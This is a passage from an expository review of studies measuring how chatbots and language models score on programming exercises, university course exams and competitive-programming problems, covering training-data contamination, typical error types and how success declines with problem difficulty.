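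On CodingBat, GPT-3.5 solved 69 of the 72 tasks and the newer GPT-4 solved 68. Two of GPT-4's four failures occurred because its code imported a library, which CodingBat forbids. GPT-3.5 already solved nearly every task, so the test left little room to show improvement, and a difference of one task is too small to show which model is better. Read alone in mid-2023, this study might have suggested that GPT-4 was no better at programming than GPT-3.5.

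Which company's chatbot a study tested mattered at least as much as which version. Piccolo and colleagues also gave 66 of their exercises to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. It solved half on the first attempt and 68% within ten. They chose the 66 to cover every assignment in the course but did not report ChatGPT's score on them, so the comparison with ChatGPT's 75.5% is only approximate.

### Problems from the training data

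Contamination is the presence of a test's problems or solutions in a model's training data. Training adjusts a language model to give a high probability to each next piece of the training text. If that text contains a problem followed by a working program, perhaps copied on dozens of websites, the model becomes likely to produce something close to that program when given the problem. It can then get the problem right without working out a method, so its success is a poor guide to how it would do on a new one. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a model that has trained on thousands of loops that add up lists can write such a loop for an exercise that nobody has posted before.

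OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so researchers cannot search it for a given problem. But companies often announce a cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends, and a problem that first appeared after the cutoff cannot be in the data. Researchers can therefore compare the model's success on older and newer problems of equal difficulty. If success stays level across the cutoff, contamination probably did little to raise the score. A sharp drop at the cutoff suggests that it raised the score a lot.

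In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, according to OpenAI. They collected 4,957 Codeforces problems from contests between February 2010 and November 2023, rated 800 to 2400 for difficulty. GPT-4 wrote one C++ program for each problem, with randomness in its output turned off, and the researchers submitted the programs to Codeforces. The site accepted the following shares of programs.

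| Difficulty rating | Problems from October 2010 to September 2021 | Problems from October 2021 to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1100 | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| 1200 to 1600 | 43.7% | 0% |
| 1700 to 2400 | 11.4% | 0% |

Even when GPT-4 wrote five different programs for each problem, it still did much better on the older problems than on the newer ones. In the easiest group, at least one program was right for 94% of the older problems and 20% of the newer ones. In the middle group, the figures were 69% and 3%.

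The drop could also have occurred because Codeforces problems became harder for models around 2021, even if problems with the same rating stayed equally hard for people. In that case, other models should also do worse from the same date. Huang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4 with DeepSeek-Coder, a 2023 model whose training data probably extended well beyond September 2021. On the easiest problems from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4 solved 73.2% and DeepSeek-Coder 22.7%. On the easiest problems from after September 2021, GPT-4 solved 11.5% and DeepSeek-Coder 12.5%, so GPT-4 no longer had a lead.

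DeepSeek-Coder also lost nearly half of its successes, so the newer problems may have been harder for models. Part of its decline could also reflect contamination, since the later period includes problems that appeared too late to be in its training data. But even if the whole decline came from harder problems, and GPT-4 had suffered in the same proportion, GPT-4 would still have solved about 40% of the newer problems, and it solved only 11.5%. Greater difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4's decline.

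The researchers also produced the effect deliberately by further training two models, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, on about 7,000 problems from before 2017, with roughly ten solutions for each. Both models then did much better on Codeforces problems from before 2017 but no better on recent ones. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a comparison of dates, because the researchers knew what they had added to the training data.

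GPT-4 failed nearly nine in ten of the older problems in the hardest group, although solutions to many of them had probably been online for years. The comparison also doesn't show whether a model reproduces a program nearly word for word or has learned the method for a particular problem and writes its own version, because in both cases it would do well on problems from before the cutoff and badly on later ones.

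Familiar material can also cause errors. One assignment in the OCaml course used Church numerals, a standard way of representing whole numbers as functions, but the teachers had swapped the order of the two inputs. Although the problem text contained the new definition, ChatGPT wrote code for the usual order, and the program failed the type check. When Geng and colleagues changed "Church" to "Charles" in the text and kept the definition, ChatGPT's code followed it. The homework dated from autumn 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended, so the exact problem was new to the model, but the name "Church" was enough to make it produce the textbook version.

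### Could contamination explain the 96%?

Model solutions to all the CodingBat tasks were on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Kiesler and Schiffner point out that ChatGPT may have been trained on them. They had no newer tasks for comparison, so the size of any effect on its success rate is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT would have done well on CodingBat even without having seen the solutions. As far as the teachers knew, none of Piccolo's exercises had appeared in public before the test, except six from an online course. ChatGPT solved three quarters of the set on its first attempt, although many of the exercises were harder than CodingBat's because they involved files, tables and pattern matching. GPT-4's mistakes also suggest that it was not simply copying, since it imported a library that CodingBat forbids, which a published solution would not do. The Codeforces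 result does not apply directly to CodingBat, because knowing the solution helps more with a contest problem, where finding the method is the hard part, than with a beginner's exercise.

Other results weakly suggest that contamination has a larger effect. Savelka and colleagues cite a 96% pass rate for Codex on 115 problems from HackerRank, a public practice site, and a 28.8% success rate on the first attempt for 164 problems that researchers wrote by hand for a test. Contamination could explain the gap, but the HackerRank problems may also have been easier or marked more generously. Being well known evidently wasn't enough to make a problem easy for Codex, which averaged only about 50% on variants of the Rainfall problem, an exercise in averaging numbers that researchers in computing education have studied for decades.

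Contamination may have raised the Kattis score too. Hendrycks and colleagues had gathered Kattis problems for their test in 2021, so some of the 127 were probably on the web in several places before ChatGPT's training data ended. Dunder and colleagues did not record when each problem first appeared. If contamination did raise the score, ChatGPT's success rate on new problems of the same kind would have been below 15%.

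It is therefore unknown how much of the gap between CodingBat and Kattis is due to each of difficulty, format and earlier exposure. A researcher in 2023 could have separated them by writing new exercises in CodingBat's style, rewriting the easiest Kattis problems as functions, and giving both sets to the same version of ChatGPT. None of the studies in the table did this. Researchers can still compare results on problems published before and after the training cutoff of any later model, if the cutoff is known, but they need new problems for each model because those that were fresh for GPT-4 may be in its successors' training data.

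## How chatbots of 2025 and 2026 score in a first-year programming course

In a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia, the chatbots of late 2025 mostly scored above the average student. Lepp and Kaimre (2026), in *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, gave five chatbots the course's tests and exam, and the instructor marked the answers like students' work. The course teaches object-oriented programming, which organises a program into classes. Students must take a Python course first, so it is closer to CS2 than CS1, although most students are new to Java.

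Two programming tests worth 16 points each and a final exam worth 33 make up almost 64% of the grade. In each test, students have 105 minutes to write a whole program, such as one for renting out laptops and tablets, from an outline that lists the classes and what each must contain. They can run and debug the program, but it scores zero if it does not compile at the end. The exam lasts 60 minutes, and students may not run any code. It has 13 short questions worth 2 points each and a long one worth 6. The remaining point is for a declaration of honesty, and the chatbots' totals seem to include it too.

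Lepp and Kaimre tested the chatbots that students named most often in a survey: the free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, and the paid M365 Copilot, which students get through the university. In that survey, 88% of respondents had used AI for the course at least once. Lepp and Kaimre entered each task in Estonian, added no instructions and took the first answer. Each chatbot wrote programs for three versions of each test and answered ten exam questions on each topic.

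### How the scores compare with the students'

The table gives average scores. The last two rows come from an earlier study of the same tests and exam, *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2025). Both studies use the same student results for comparison.

| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 |
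| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 |
| M365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 |
| Students, average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 |
| Students, median | 15.70 | 14.75 | 27.33 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, 2025 study | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 |
| Copilot, 2025 study | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 |

On test 1, the student average of 14.61 is misleading because it was pulled down by zeros for programs that did not compile. The median student scored 15.7, about the same as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The chatbots had a clearer lead in the exam, where ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did better than three quarters of the students, although none of the five chatbots reached the top tenth.

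Of the 30 programs the chatbots wrote for the two tests, 28 compiled, and all 28 scored at least 15 points. ChatGPT and DeepSeek lost a quarter of a point on every version of test 1 because they did not specify the file encoding, which determines what letters the bytes in a file stand for. ChatGPT lost a point on every version of test 2, apparently because it made some methods (the functions inside a class) available to the whole program instead of only to their own class. The task stated this requirement indirectly, which Lepp and Kaimre suspect is why ChatGPT missed it.

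Such deductions are small but frequent. ChatGPT averaged 96% on the two tests, though none of its six programs earned full marks. Of all 30 programs, 18 earned full marks, so the chatbots would have scored 60% under all-or-nothing grading, compared with 92% under the course's point system.

### Two programs that scored zero

Copilot's average on test 1 and Claude's on test 2 are low because each wrote one program that did not compile.

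In Java, single quotation marks enclose exactly one character, and double ones enclose text of any length. Copilot's program had to print a registration number, and Copilot chose to put single quotation marks around it. In simplified form, the faulty line was

```
"number='" + number + '''
```

where the plus signs join pieces of text. The last piece should be a single quotation mark, but the compiler reads the first two of the three marks as an empty character, which Java does not allow. Writing `"'"` instead would have fixed it. The program had another mistake, in how some classes produced their text descriptions, and Lepp and Kaimre would have given it 15 points if it had compiled.

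Claude's program was missing an import, a line at the top of a Java file, such as `import java.util.List;`, that tells the compiler where to find a library class. With that one line, the program would have earned all 16 points.

With these corrections, Copilot's average on test 1 rises from 10.67 to 15.67. Claude's average on test 2 rises from 10.67 to 16, which moves it from last place to a tie for first. The average over all 30 programs rises only from 14.75 to 15.78. Ranking the chatbots by their test averages would therefore mostly reflect which ones happened to make a compile error in one of three attempts.

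Copilot's 10.67 on test 1, which has a pass mark of 12, is an average over three versions of its program. Two would have earned a student 16 points and the third zero. The third version did not compile, and a student could have seen the error message immediately by compiling it during the test. The chatbots' single answers went to the instructor without this check, so the comparison on the tests is somewhat unfair to them. The exam is fairer in this respect, because students could not run code there either.

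In the 2025 study, all 12 programs by ChatGPT-3.5 and Copilot compiled, while in the 2026 study one program in 15 failed to compile. This difference could be due to chance, so it does not show that newer chatbots make more compile errors. Even at the 2026 failure rate, there is a 44% chance that all 12 programs would compile.

### Why the short questions cost more marks

The programs that compiled earned 99% of the points on average, but the exam answers earned 92%. One might expect the opposite, since a whole program has many more places to go wrong than a question about a few lines of code.

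Each chatbot lost between 2.0 and 3.5 of the exam's 33 points. Questions on interfaces, abstract classes and pictures accounted for 63% to 77% of each chatbot's lost points, although they were worth only 10 points in total.

An interface is a list of methods that a class promises to provide. An abstract class is an unfinished class that can leave some methods for other classes, called subclasses, to fill in. The rental program in test 1 required an abstract class that implements an interface for comparing items by serial number, and the chatbots generally got this kind of structure right. In the exam, however, DeepSeek, Copilot and Claude wrongly answered that an abstract class must itself provide every method of an interface it implements, when it can leave them to its subclasses. All five chatbots made mistakes about whether an interface can contain constants, which Java allows.

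A likely reason is that a model can write a working program using only common forms, which appear in countless programs it can learn from, while the exam also tests what else the language permits. For example, Java allows the word `abstract` before a method in an interface, but programmers leave it out because it usually adds nothing. Every chatbot except Gemini said the word was not allowed there. Lepp and Kaimre (2025) similarly suggested that chatbots are more likely to make mistakes on uncommon cases, though neither study tested this directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) found a related pattern in exams from Tel Aviv University, where older models such as GPT-4o did better on fundamental topics than on abstract concepts.

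The marking scheme also widens the gap. A chatbot could lose a third of a short question's 2 points for one wrong choice, but lost a quarter of a point out of 16 for forgetting the file encoding. The percentages therefore exaggerate how much better the chatbots were at writing programs than at answering questions about them.

The long question often required every valid answer. One version shows code with gaps, each of which takes a single word or stays blank, and students must list all the possibilities and explain them. The chatbots often gave just one, such as `public`, when other words would also have worked. One valid word is enough in a program, but here the incomplete answers lost marks. Copilot averaged 5.05 of the 6 points and the other four chatbots between 5.58 and 5.73, so this weakness was common but lost them few marks. When their answers were right, the chatbots generally explained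 them well. They may also be good at explaining things to beginners. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, found that models such as Gemini 3 Flash can give better answers than educators typically do.

Of all the topics, the chatbots lost the most marks on pictures. These questions show the output of a graphics program and ask which code produced it, or show code and ask which picture it produces. The averages and their spread imply that ChatGPT got seven of ten right, Claude six, Copilot five and Gemini four. With only ten questions per chatbot, these differences could easily be due to chance. The chatbots often described correctly what the code would draw but still chose the wrong picture. In one answer, a chatbot placed a black square at the bottom and a red circle at the top, when the image had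 them the other way round.

### What changed between the two studies

ChatGPT's exam score rose from 23.82 in the 2025 study to 31.01 in the 2026 study. In the earlier study, three quarters of the students scored higher than ChatGPT. The papers appeared about a year apart, but the models they tested are more than a year apart. Lepp and Kaimre first tested ChatGPT-3.5 because students could use it for free. That generation of ChatGPT solved 15% of the Kattis problems in spring 2023.

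Scores rose partly because the chatbots could now be given questions with pictures. In the 2025 study, the researchers could not enter these questions, so each chatbot lost 2 points. ChatGPT-5.2 earned an average of 1.4 points on them, about a fifth of its total gain. Copilot rose from 27.13 to 29.49, and 1 point of that 2.36-point gain came from the picture questions.

Most of the remaining improvement is in ordinary programming knowledge. ChatGPT's average on questions about strings (pieces of text), files and lists rose from 1.0 to a perfect 2.0. Both older chatbots failed every question about stacks, a data structure in which the last item added is the first to come out. In 2026, all five chatbots did well on data structures, with one wrong answer from Gemini. In test 2, the older ChatGPT repeatedly sorted items in the wrong direction, possibly because of the Estonian term for "non-decreasing".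 The newer one didn't make this mistake in the test, but it did once in the exam. Lepp and Kaimre did not repeat the tasks in English, so any remaining effect of the language is unknown, but with scores this high it can only be small.

Some mistakes persisted across both studies. Chatbots gave only one answer when a question asked for all of them, and they confused the rules for interfaces and abstract classes.

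The 2026 results still use one answer per task, and a second answer from the same chatbot might have compiled where the first did not, or the reverse. With 2 of 30 programs failing to compile, the true failure rate could be from about 1% to 22%. Four of the five chatbots were free versions, all five ran on default settings, and newer models have since overtaken them. The scores are therefore best read as what a student could get for free by pasting in a task at that time. They also leave out the homework and the two group projects, so they do not show what grade a chatbot would get for the whole course.

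### A lower mark for a program at Delft

ChatGPT scored far lower in a first-year Java course at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands than it did at Tartu. *Pragmatic Use of Generative AI in an Introductory Programming Course* (Overklift and Zaidman, 2026) describes a 2025 lecture in which the teachers had ChatGPT solve an old programming exam and then marked the answer with the students. The program compiled and looked good at first sight, but it earned only about 6.7 out of 10 under the course's marking scheme, which is normally a pass in the Netherlands.

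At Tartu, the outline prescribes the classes and most of their contents, whereas students taking the Delft exam have to design the classes themselves from a four-page problem description with hints. They also have to document the program and write unit tests, which are small programs that check parts of the main one. ChatGPT's tests were incomplete, its documentation was lacking, and its class design led to duplicated code. It also broke conventions that students knew from the course but that the exam did not state. A marker who checked only the program's output would have missed most of these faults.

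One mistake would have mattered anywhere: ChatGPT copied a formula from the assignment into code incorrectly.

An example from an earlier lecture is more debatable. ChatGPT wrote a class for people, with a method that checks whether two people are equal. The method causes no trouble until a programmer adds a subclass for students with a similar method. A person can then equal a student of the same name and age, even though the student does not equal the person. Overklift and Zaidman teach a check that avoids this, but many experienced Java programmers use ChatGPT's version.

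The mark of 6.7 is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would do on Delft's exams in general, because it comes from one answer to one exam and the teachers wanted to convince students that they still needed to learn programming. It does show that a high score at Tartu may not carry over to a course that also marks design, testing and documentation.

### Newer models on questions for beginners

In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) tested newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on short Python programs like those in CS1 exams. The models had to work out what each program does without running it. One program checks whether a list has any elements and whether the first element is 1. Beginners may expect it to crash on an empty list, but Python skips the second check when the first one fails.

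All six models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 60 multiple-choice and true/false questions correctly. On the 27 questions that also made sense without answer options, they got between 25 and 27 right when the options were removed. A much smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, got 50 of the 60 and 17 of the 27.

Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had written the questions, and four needed revision after a manual check. Models may do better on questions written by a model than on a teacher's. The questions also cover basic Python, and none involve pictures. The perfect scores therefore do not show that newer models have overcome the weaknesses seen at Tartu, though they suggest that the leading models have little room to improve on simple questions of this type.

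### An algorithms exam at Peking University

Models still score differently from one another on exams in later courses. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, had ten language models take the final exam of a data structures and algorithms course at Peking University alongside 120 students. Models and students submitted programs to the same online judge, and the models could revise a rejected program a few times.

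| Difficulty intended by the teacher | Models that solved it, of 10 | Students who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 95.8% |
| Basic | 10 | 88.3% |
| Medium | 10 | 83.3% |
| Medium | 10 | 79.2% |
| Harder | 10 | 25.0% |
| Medium-hard | 9 | 5.0% |
| Hard | 9 | 1.7% |
| Extremely hard | 1 | 0% |

The average model solved 6.9 of the eight problems, while the average student solved 3.8. On five of the problems, every model that succeeded did so with its first submission. Only ChatGPT solved all eight, and it needed three submissions for the hardest problem, which no other model solved.

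The problems that fewer students solved also tended to be the ones that fewer models solved, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Rank correlation compares only the order of the problems, so it does not reflect the large gap between the students' and models' success rates. All ten models solved a problem that three quarters of the students did not. Time partly explains the gap, since 97.5% of the students never submitted anything for the hardest problem. The results are a poor basis for ranking particular models, because Yan and colleagues did not keep a complete record of the model versions and acknowledge that ChatGPT may have been trained on public problems from the judge.

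The researchers also asked a model to rate the difficulty of problems from 1 to 5, given the problem text and a reference solution. They accessed the model through an intermediary under the name GPT-5.6 Sol and could not confirm its identity. For 79 problems from 11 exams in the algorithms course, the rank correlation between its ratings and the share of students who solved each problem was −0.87. The correlation was weaker, at −0.55, for 106 problems from an introductory computing course.

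Across the 16 introductory exams, an exam's average difficulty rating had almost no relation to how well students did on it. In autumn 2021, domestic and international students took exams with many of the same problems and similar average ratings, but an average of 69% of students in one group solved each problem, compared with 38% in the other. Results can depend more on who is in the class than on how hard the problems are, so a chatbot that beats the average student in one introductory course may score below the average in another with equally difficult exams.

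## Why models fail more often as problems get harder

To write a program that passes every hidden test, a model has to work out what the problem statement requires, find a method, handle unusual inputs, make the program fast enough and keep its parts consistent. A single mistake usually makes the program fail at least one test. Harder problems involve more decisions, and the right choice is often less obvious.

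### Where a solution goes wrong

*Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems* (Catir, Claesson and Tsoupidi, 2025) tested GitHub Copilot, a code generator called CodePal, and two freely available chat models on three introductory problems and nine from more advanced courses in Sweden and Greece. Each tool wrote a program for each problem in Python, Java and C, and the researchers ran every program on 1,000 random inputs. Of the 36 introductory programs, 28 were correct on every input, compared with only three of the 108 advanced ones, all written by Copilot. The researchers traced several of the near misses to a single flaw.

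One problem asks for the fewest steps that bring several televisions to the same channel. Each step raises one television by one channel, and no television can be raised twice in a row. If three televisions are on channels 3, 5 and 5, a program that omits this rule outputs 2, because two raises bring the first television to channel 5. The right answer is 5, because all three have to reach channel 6, which takes three raises of the first television with one raise of each of the others in between. An online judge would have rejected two programs that omitted the rule, even though they gave the right answer on 96.4% of the inputs, presumably because the rule matters only when one television is far behind the rest.

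Some requirements are not in the problem statement. In the pair-counting problem from the first section, the answer can be as high as 20 billion. Java's usual type for whole numbers only goes up to about 2.1 billion, so a Java program that counts with it can print a wrong answer even if its method is correct.

Outright misreading of the problem seems rare. For *Idea First, Code Later*, an expert contestant checked 22 solution plans that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 wrote for 11 contest problems. Only one plan seriously misunderstood its problem. It added a condition that was not in the statement and so excluded valid solutions.

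The tools had more trouble choosing an algorithm. In another problem from Catir and colleagues, the goal is to pack for a house move in as few boxes as possible. Copilot's program fills a box until the next item does not fit, then opens a new one and never goes back to earlier boxes. If each box holds 10 kg and the items weigh 6, 5, 4 and 5 kg, it uses three boxes, although two are enough (6 with 4, and 5 with 5). The program was right on 754 of the 1,000 inputs. All the tools wrote similar shortcuts, and when the researchers asked Copilot for a complete method, it produced another shortcut.

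Edge cases are unusual inputs that a method that usually works may handle wrongly. To find the highest of several temperatures, a program can start from a very low value and replace it whenever a higher one appears. Three programs in Java and C started from what these languages call the minimum decimal number, which is actually the smallest number above zero. If the temperatures are −4 and −9, such a program reports roughly 0 instead of −4. These programs were right on 96.9% of the random inputs, but someone writing tests for a judge would probably deliberately include a list of negative temperatures.

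A sound idea can also be too slow, like the double loop for counting pairs. *Idea First, Code Later* gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 planned to compare shapes on a grid by checking every cell for each position of a shape, when checking the border cells was enough. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, that means a million checks per position instead of a few thousand.

Finally, the parts of a program have to work together. In a game about a cow crossing a field, cells become blocked at certain times. The input can list the same cell twice, say as blocked from time 3 and from time 8. Copilot's C program kept whichever time was listed last, so its path search, though correct in itself, could lead the cow through a blocked cell. Keeping the smaller number would have fixed this. The program was right on 77.4% of the inputs. Larger programs have many more places for such a mismatch, because 5 parts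 form 10 pairs that might conflict, and 20 parts form 190.

The tools often recognised the standard problem behind a story but failed to adapt the standard method. For a problem about electrical outlets, at least five of the twelve programs named the right technique, yet none gave a correct answer to any input, mostly because they didn't handle the requirement that the network start at a specified point. These were older models, and CodePal ran mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models that took the 2026 exam at Peking University did much better in a comparable course, but they were allowed to revise rejected programs.

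### How small errors add up

Suppose a solution takes n steps, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is pⁿ. At p = 0.95, this is 77% for 5 steps but only 13% for 40. At p = 0.99, it is 95% for 5 steps and 67% for 40. A small gain in reliability therefore makes a much bigger difference to a long program than to a beginner's exercise. Barbero Jiménez (2024), in *An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises*, cites early experiments in which Codex wrote worse code as the number of logical steps increased.

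The formula is too simple, because steps are not independent. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of the problems, and each step right with probability 0.9 on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 0.95, but it solves 51% of the 40-step problems instead of the 13% that the formula gives, because all its errors fall in half of the problems.

*Idea First, Code Later* has evidence that real errors cluster this way. The researchers gave models 83 contest problems, first without a plan and then with one written by an expert. They divided the problems into thirds by how many human teams had solved them. If GPT-5 can code its own correct plans as reliably as the expert's, dividing its score without the expert's plan by its score with it gives a rough estimate of how often it found a correct plan.

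| Problems | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the expert's plan | Estimated share of correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 92.3% | 96.2% | 96% |
| Middle third | 75.0% | 92.9% | 81% |
| Hardest third | 37.9% | 62.1% | 61% |

Planning and coding both failed more often on the hardest problems. The second column probably understates GPT-5's coding ability, because the experts wrote their plans for readers who know standard contest techniques. DeepSeek-R1 even did slightly better with its own plans (45.8%) than with the experts' (43.4%).

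An early mistake, such as choosing the wrong plan, can also make the rest of the work useless, even if the code carries out that plan well. Of the 15 plans that the expert contestant judged correct, 12 led to accepted programs, while none of the 7 judged incorrect did.

However, the formula ignores a model's ability to check and repair its work. If a model makes an error at 5% of the steps but fixes four fifths of these errors, p rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and its success rate on 40 steps rises from 13% to 67%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test on software-engineering tasks, the leading systems solve about 99% of tasks. If each task took 40 independent steps and a system could repair nothing, it would need an error rate of about one step in 4,000 to match that result. It is more plausible that these systems catch many of their own mistakes.

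### Success as a function of difficulty rating

The Elo formula from the first section describes how success falls as problems get harder, without counting steps. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings in *LiveCodeBench Pro* to compare 20 models with human contestants. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces and other major contests, each before its solutions appeared online, to reduce contamination. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, had a rating of 2116. It solved 83.1% of the problems rated up to 2000, 53.5% of those between 2000 and 3000, and, like every other model, none above 3000.

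The formula gives a solver rated 2116 a 95% chance of solving a problem rated 1600, 66% at 2000, 10% at 2500 and 0.6% at 3000. Such a solver would be expected to solve fewer than one of 100 problems rated 3000. The zero on the hardest problems is therefore the expected result of a smooth decline and isn't evidence of a special barrier at 3000.

The other two scores fit the curve less well. The formula predicts a 53.5% success rate for problems rated about 2090, near the bottom of a range that extends to 3000. It predicts 83.1% for problems rated about 1840, which is high for a group that includes every problem up to 2000. Unless the problems clustered around these ratings, o4-mini-high's success rate declined more gradually as problems got harder than that of a human with the same rating. This could be because its skill varied more between kinds of problem, so it failed some easy problems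 and solved some difficult ones.

Ratings have risen a lot since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a rating of 2887 for the model on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark that adds new problems over time. At this rating, the formula gives a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. According to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, even a rating of 2700 is higher than that of about 99.9% of human competitors.

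### Which kinds of problem were hardest in 2025

Medallists from programming olympiads labelled each problem in LiveCodeBench Pro by topic and by what makes it hard. Knowledge-heavy problems require a known technique and often long code. Logic-heavy problems require a careful derivation, and observation-heavy problems depend on an insight that makes the rest easy.

The Colouring Game, a Codeforces problem, is observation-heavy. Alice and Bob take turns on a row of red and blue cells. Alice picks two adjacent cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white. Bob does the same with blue, and whoever cannot move loses. The player with more cells of their own colour always wins. If they have equal numbers, the result depends on the lengths of the stretches in which the colours alternate. A contestant who works out small cases can notice that, for stretches of 100 cells or more, the values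 that decide the game repeat every 34 cells. The program then takes fewer than twenty lines. Because the difficulty lies in one or two steps, the formula pⁿ explains little of it.

Models did worst on problems of this kind. The table compares the average difficulty of several topics for people with how well the models did on them.

| Topic | Average difficulty rating | Models' performance |
|---|---|---|
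| Segment trees (a data structure for questions about ranges of a list) | 2629 | o4-mini-high above grandmaster level |
| Dynamic programming (building an answer from those to smaller problems) | 2431 | o4-mini-high above grandmaster level |
| Combinatorics (counting arrangements) | 2423 | o4-mini-high above grandmaster level |
| Interactive problems (the program exchanges messages with the judge) | 2152 | o4-mini-high at about 1500 |
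| Case work (many cases that need separate treatment) | 1713 | All but o4-mini-high below 1500 |
| Greedy methods (taking the best immediate choice each time) | 1708 | Most models below 1500 |
| Ad hoc problems (no standard method) | 1578 | Most models below 1500 |

The best model reached grandmaster level, a Codeforces rating of about 2400 or higher, only on topics whose problems are among the hardest for people. It did much worse on some topics that people find easier. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the training data contains standard techniques word for word, but not new insights. Checking by hand, they also found that missed edge cases were a prominent cause of failure for all models.

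They then compared 125 rejected programs by o3-mini, another OpenAI model, with 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also failed the sample tests 45 more times. Human contestants can run their programs but the model could not, so this difference may reflect missing tools more than ability. ChatGPT could not run its programs in the Kattis experiment either.

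Zheng and colleagues conclude that models are strong at coding and weak at ideas. But a model and a person with the same rating succeed about equally often overall, so if the model is better at coding, it must be worse at something else. Coding can be a relative strength and still cause many failures, as GPT-5's results with the expert's plans show.

### The test on 315 Codeforces problems

A year later, Jha and Jha tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o on 315 problems, 15 for each combination of seven types of algorithm and three levels of difficulty. Their main results come from a prompt that asked for a plan and a proof before the Python program.

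| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (800 to 1400) | 91.4% | 61.9% |
| Medium (1401 to 1900) | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| Hard (1901 to 3500) | 28.6% | 9.5% |
| Weakest type of algorithm | 60.0% | 28.9% |
| Strongest type of algorithm | 68.9% | 42.2% |
| Rejected: wrong answer | 80 programs | 183 programs |
| Rejected: compile error | 31 programs | 6 programs |
| Rejected: run-time error | 3 programs | 10 programs |
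| Rejected: time limit exceeded | 1 program | 0 programs |

Difficulty mattered much more than the type of algorithm. Claude did best on data structures and worst on dynamic programming and binary search, but by only 4 problems out of 45. GPT-4o did worst on greedy problems, solving 6 fewer than in its best categories. Chance could explain either difference. The categories are also rather blurred, because a problem with several labels was counted only under whichever came first on a fixed list. For example, one labeled both dynamic programming and greedy counted only as dynamic programming.

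Claude's 31 compile errors are surprising because it handled difficult algorithms. The limit on answer length is a likelier cause than Jha and Jha's main explanation, a loss of formatting discipline in long answers. They capped answers at 2,048 tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, and Claude often wrote more than 1,000 before starting the program. A program cut off in the middle of a line or bracket is invalid Python. When the prompt asked only for code, Claude made 9 compile errors.

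Answer lengths in LiveCodeBench Pro support this explanation. An older Claude model without extended reasoning averaged 3,554 tokens per problem there, well above Jha and Jha's cap, while GPT-4o averaged 1,133, which would explain why it made few compile errors with the same prompt. Jha and Jha acknowledge that the cap occasionally cut off Claude's answers but do not report how often, so it is unclear how many of the 31 errors the cap caused.

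The cap probably affected hard problems most, since they tend to need longer answers. But even if all 31 compile errors had occurred on hard problems and all those programs would otherwise have been right, Claude would have solved 61 of the 105 hard problems, or 58%, still far below its 91.4% on easy ones. The cap may also have caused some of the wrong answers, since a program that is cut short can still run.

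Lenient tests are probably why Jha and Jha found almost no slow programs, so their results are poor evidence that models rarely choose slow methods. They used only a few public tests, which are usually small, and allowed five seconds for each, so the double loop for counting pairs would pass easily. *Idea First, Code Later* used the contests' full tests and found that exceeding the time limit was disproportionately common among the Claude models' failures.

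The problems also came from a collection released before either model's training cutoff, so the models may have seen solutions, as Jha and Jha acknowledge. GPT-4o's results on LiveCodeBench Pro suggest how much the old problems and weak tests together might matter. It solved 9.9% of the problems rated up to 2000 there and none of the harder ones, for an overall rating of 592. In Jha and Jha's test, it solved 106 of the 210 problems rated up to 1900 (50%) and 10 of the 105 rated higher. By the Elo formula, a solver rated 592 has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of solving a problem rated 1901.

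Differences in prompts and the mix of problems may explain part of this gap, but it is probably too large for them to be the main cause. The percentages in Jha and Jha's study therefore probably overstate how well the models would do on new problems with full tests. The decline with difficulty is more reliable, since it also appears in LiveCodeBench Pro.

### Is what is hard for people hard for models?

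Problems that are harder for people are broadly harder for models too. The Kattis problems that ChatGPT solved mostly had low difficulty ratings, and the order of difficulty in the Peking exam was much the same for students and models. Barbero Jiménez found a similar pattern when testing GPT-4o-mini on more than 14,000 tasks from Codewars, a practice site with eight levels of difficulty. The model did better than people on the two easiest levels and about equally well on the middle ones, but it solved no tasks on the two hardest. Some people did solve tasks on those levels, though they had chosen which tasks to attempt.

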